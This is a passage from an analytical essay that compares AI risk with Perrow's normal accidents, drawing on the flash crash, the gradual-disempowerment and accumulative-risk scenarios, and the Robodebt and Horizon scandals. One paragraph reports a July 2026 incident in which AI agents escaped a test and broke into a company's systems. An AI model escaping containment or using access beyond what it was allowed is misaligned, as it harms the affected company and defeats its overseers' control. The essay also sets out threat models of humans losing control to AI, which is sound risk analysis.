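The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passing the same contracts back and forth. As volume rose, the selling program sold faster, which gave these traders more contracts to pass on.

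Other traders spread the fall from futures to shares. Many firms' systems then automatically stopped trading because prices had moved so far, which removed many of the remaining buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a cent a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards.

The crash is closer to a normal accident than anything in the three scandals. Nobody wanted it, and for some minutes the market failed at its basic function of pricing shares sensibly. The programs interacted in a loop that their owners had not planned, and nobody could have worked it out in time, since regulators needed nearly five months to do so. It is less clear that several parts failed. Most of the programs did what their owners had set them to do, though the fund company's instruction to sell at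 any price was poor.

Deliberate wrongdoing may also have contributed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. His conduct doesn't rule out a normal accident, because he did not run the market and a dishonest order can set off an interaction that nobody foresaw.

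The exchange had some slack because its designers had built in a five-second pause, as Perrow says designers of tightly coupled systems must. That was long enough for buyers to return. But a pause helps only if it is safe to stop the system. Critch and Krueger (2020) warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that shutting down many AI systems at once could be dangerous even if each can stop safely on its own. Similarly, a hospital that can manage without one doctor could not manage if all its doctors were off sick.

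A price limit in the selling program might have prevented this particular crash. But trading firms keep their programs secret from one another and could hardly have tested every combination, so some crash of this kind would plausibly have happened however careful they were. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident raises the same question of whether many AI agents can together cause harm that nobody planned, faster than anyone can stop it.

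### Gradual disempowerment: harm without a breakdown

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The paper suggests it may matter even more that these systems have always needed people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which limits how badly it can treat them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

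If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, this need disappears. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. People who lose influence in one area also lose it in others, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Remedies can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income to replace lost wages. People can buy food again, but they now depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually and permanently lose all influence over their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

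Nothing in this process has to break down. Each AI system could carry out its instructions successfully while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. By Perrow's definition, people could even lose control of a booming economy without an accident, because its output would continue.

The process does have interactive complexity. A policy could protect household incomes but weaken democracy, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow looked for in reactors. Those in charge could also mistake economic growth for proof that all was well. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

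However, the coupling is loose at first, because the process takes years and a government can change a tax or bring back human officials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself permanent disempowerment. People may keep real decision rights, alternatives to AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement, all of which are forms of slack.

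This slack could shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A tax office that has trained no inspectors for fifteen years couldn't return to human inspection within a month. It would have only one way of doing its work, which is one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling.

People could prevent gradual disempowerment only by acting together. A company or country that holds back alone may lose business or power to others, but if all of them held back, the process would stop. The obstacle is competition rather than unforeseeable interactions, and an agreement could in principle limit competition. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

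Their case rests on argument and historical comparison, since nobody has observed the whole process. In the figures they cite, labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century and does not yet show the decline they predict.

### Accumulative risk: a slow loss of slack

Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), questions the usual assumption that an existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, must come as one decisive event. She argues that smaller harms, usually treated as ethical or social problems, could add up until they pass a critical threshold. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights together wear down society's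 ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario ends in a breakdown. The earlier years use up slack, much as a household that spends its savings on one repair after another may be unable to replace a broken boiler it could once have afforded easily. When the final shock comes, several weakened systems could fail together faster than anyone can respond, and that last stage could be a normal accident. The panic at the end of the 2008 crisis was similar in this respect.

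Williams and Yampolskiy describe practical drift, a related process inside a single organisation. Staff gradually depart from written procedures because their own ways of working are more efficient. The system becomes more loosely coupled, and nothing bad happens until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, which they are no longer prepared to do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control", and says that no single agent or defining event causes it. But the distinction matters for prevention, because spare capacity and emergency plans might stop the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario but would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which everything keeps working. It is easy to believe that AI could cause several of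 the harms in her scenario, but harder to show that they would combine and that people could never recover.

Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Perrow's terms, the scenarios include too little slack. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that the economic pressure to adopt AI would also affect the governments and cultures that people might use to resist it.

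The three scandals give some support to both sides. People organised and won, but about twenty years passed between Horizon's arrival in branches and the High Court's judgment against it. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before anyone has built it, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

### Wrong decisions that pile up

The slow harm most like the three scandals occurs when a system repeatedly makes the same kind of wrong decision about people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give an example from American healthcare that researchers described in 2019. A machine-learning model helped decide which high-risk patients should receive extra care, using their healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. But Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions,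 so the model underestimated their needs.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has costs of $10,000 a year and the other $7,000. If the programme admits only patients with predicted costs above $8,000, it will exclude the second patient even if the model predicts both costs perfectly.

This was not a normal accident. The model did what its developers had designed it to do, and the harm came from a single poor choice of measure. Choosing a better one did not require split-second decisions or unusual foresight. The developers were concerned about bias and still missed the problem, but they could have understood it at the time. Robodebt had a similar flaw, because it used yearly income as a substitute for fortnightly income. In both cases the substitution caused the harm, and it made little difference that only one of the systems had learned from data.

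AI could make such errors worse if many institutions use the same model. Suppose a man applies to five landlords, each of whom wrongly rejects one suitable tenant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject him is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki say more generally that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models. The model would be a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, and the man would have nowhere else to apply. But whoever runs the model could correct it at any time, so the system as a whole would not be tightly coupled.

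Future welfare systems could also be more complex than Robodebt. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts sudden failures, such as a blackout in a power grid run by AI, with slow erosion, such as the growing polarisation it associates with social media. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, AI agents interacting in a welfare system produce an implicit form of social scoring. If something like this happened, staff might examine each agent separately and find nothing wrong. The agency would still have time to investigate if somebody noticed the pattern.

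### Known hazards and unforeseen ones

Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal, Challenger and Three Mile Island were well known beforehand, and that organisations did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the view that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They draw six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn, including that constant rushing reduces safety margins and that staff hide bad news.

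Silicon Valley Bank is one of their clearer examples. An internal stress test correctly showed, early enough for the bank to act, that a rise in interest rates would hurt the value of its bonds. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers withdrew so much money that it collapsed.

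Three Mile Island supports their argument less well. They cite it as a case of scattered knowledge about maintenance, presumably meaning the closed emergency valves, which probably mattered little. Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow approvingly, writing that designers would probably have redesigned a system if they had foreseen how it would fail. Some disasters come from known hazards and others from unforeseen ones, and an investigator has to find out which in each case.

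More controversially, Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from how risk arises in specific, real systems. This is a useful corrective, since a risk score does no harm until an agency uses it to stop somebody's benefits. But it doesn't justify dismissing gradual disempowerment, which is largely about organisations and incentives. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Safety engineers also have to consider hypothetical systems, because it is much cheaper to remove a hazard from a reactor before anyone builds it.

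A writer can take catastrophic risk from AI seriously without regarding every disaster as a normal accident. Critch and Krueger are concerned with human extinction, yet they repeat Perrow's view that Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl were not normal accidents. They want to make it easier for institutions to govern AI together, but warn that interdependent institutions can fail together or interfere with each other in unexpected ways. They also suggest learning from high-reliability organisations.

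Barkett and colleagues likewise use Perrow's theory alongside another explanation, the normalisation of deviance. They argue that workers at Three Mile Island had become used to handling small faults informally, which left them unprepared for an unusual combination of faults. They see the same pattern at AI companies, where each release that causes no catastrophe makes the next one seem safer. This helps explain how competent people can hear a warning and sincerely stop treating it as one. They acknowledge that their historical cases show how such drift works, but not how often it ends in failure.

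### How far the three scandals are evidence about AI

The three scandals are good evidence of how institutions treat warnings. Officials and managers received specific objections to fairly simple methods and carried on for years. There is little reason to expect institutions to respond better to complaints about a system that nobody can fully explain.

The three cases are poor evidence of how learned systems fail. A learned model may have nothing as easy to inspect as the statute that Robodebt broke or the faulty code in Horizon. Williams and Yampolskiy cite image classifiers that give the wrong answer after someone changes a single pixel. These classifiers can rely on patterns people cannot see. The Dutch tax authority used learned models, but only to help select people for checking.

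The scandals also depended heavily on the legal power to demand money from people or prosecute them. A company that sells an AI assistant has no such power over its customers. Competition is the main force in gradual disempowerment but played little part in the three scandals, so they can't show whether gradual disempowerment is likely.

The three schemes do bear on Kulveit and colleagues' premise that human officials help keep governments tied to human interests because they can use their judgement or refuse orders. Human officials worked on all three schemes, and most went along with the harm. But the people who exposed it included a tribunal member in Australia, a witness who had worked at Fujitsu and a few Dutch MPs. If AI replaced everyone in such positions, institutions would lose the few people who do object.

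Slow harm from AI may also be harder to notice than the harm in the three scandals. People who received a Robodebt notice, or saw a shortfall on Horizon, had a figure they could dispute. A patient whom the healthcare model passed over had no such figure and could not tell that an equally ill patient had received more help, so the pattern could be discovered only by comparing many patients. People who do not know that a decision harmed them cannot take it to an ombudsman or a tribunal, so officials may never receive the kind of warning they ignored in the scandals.
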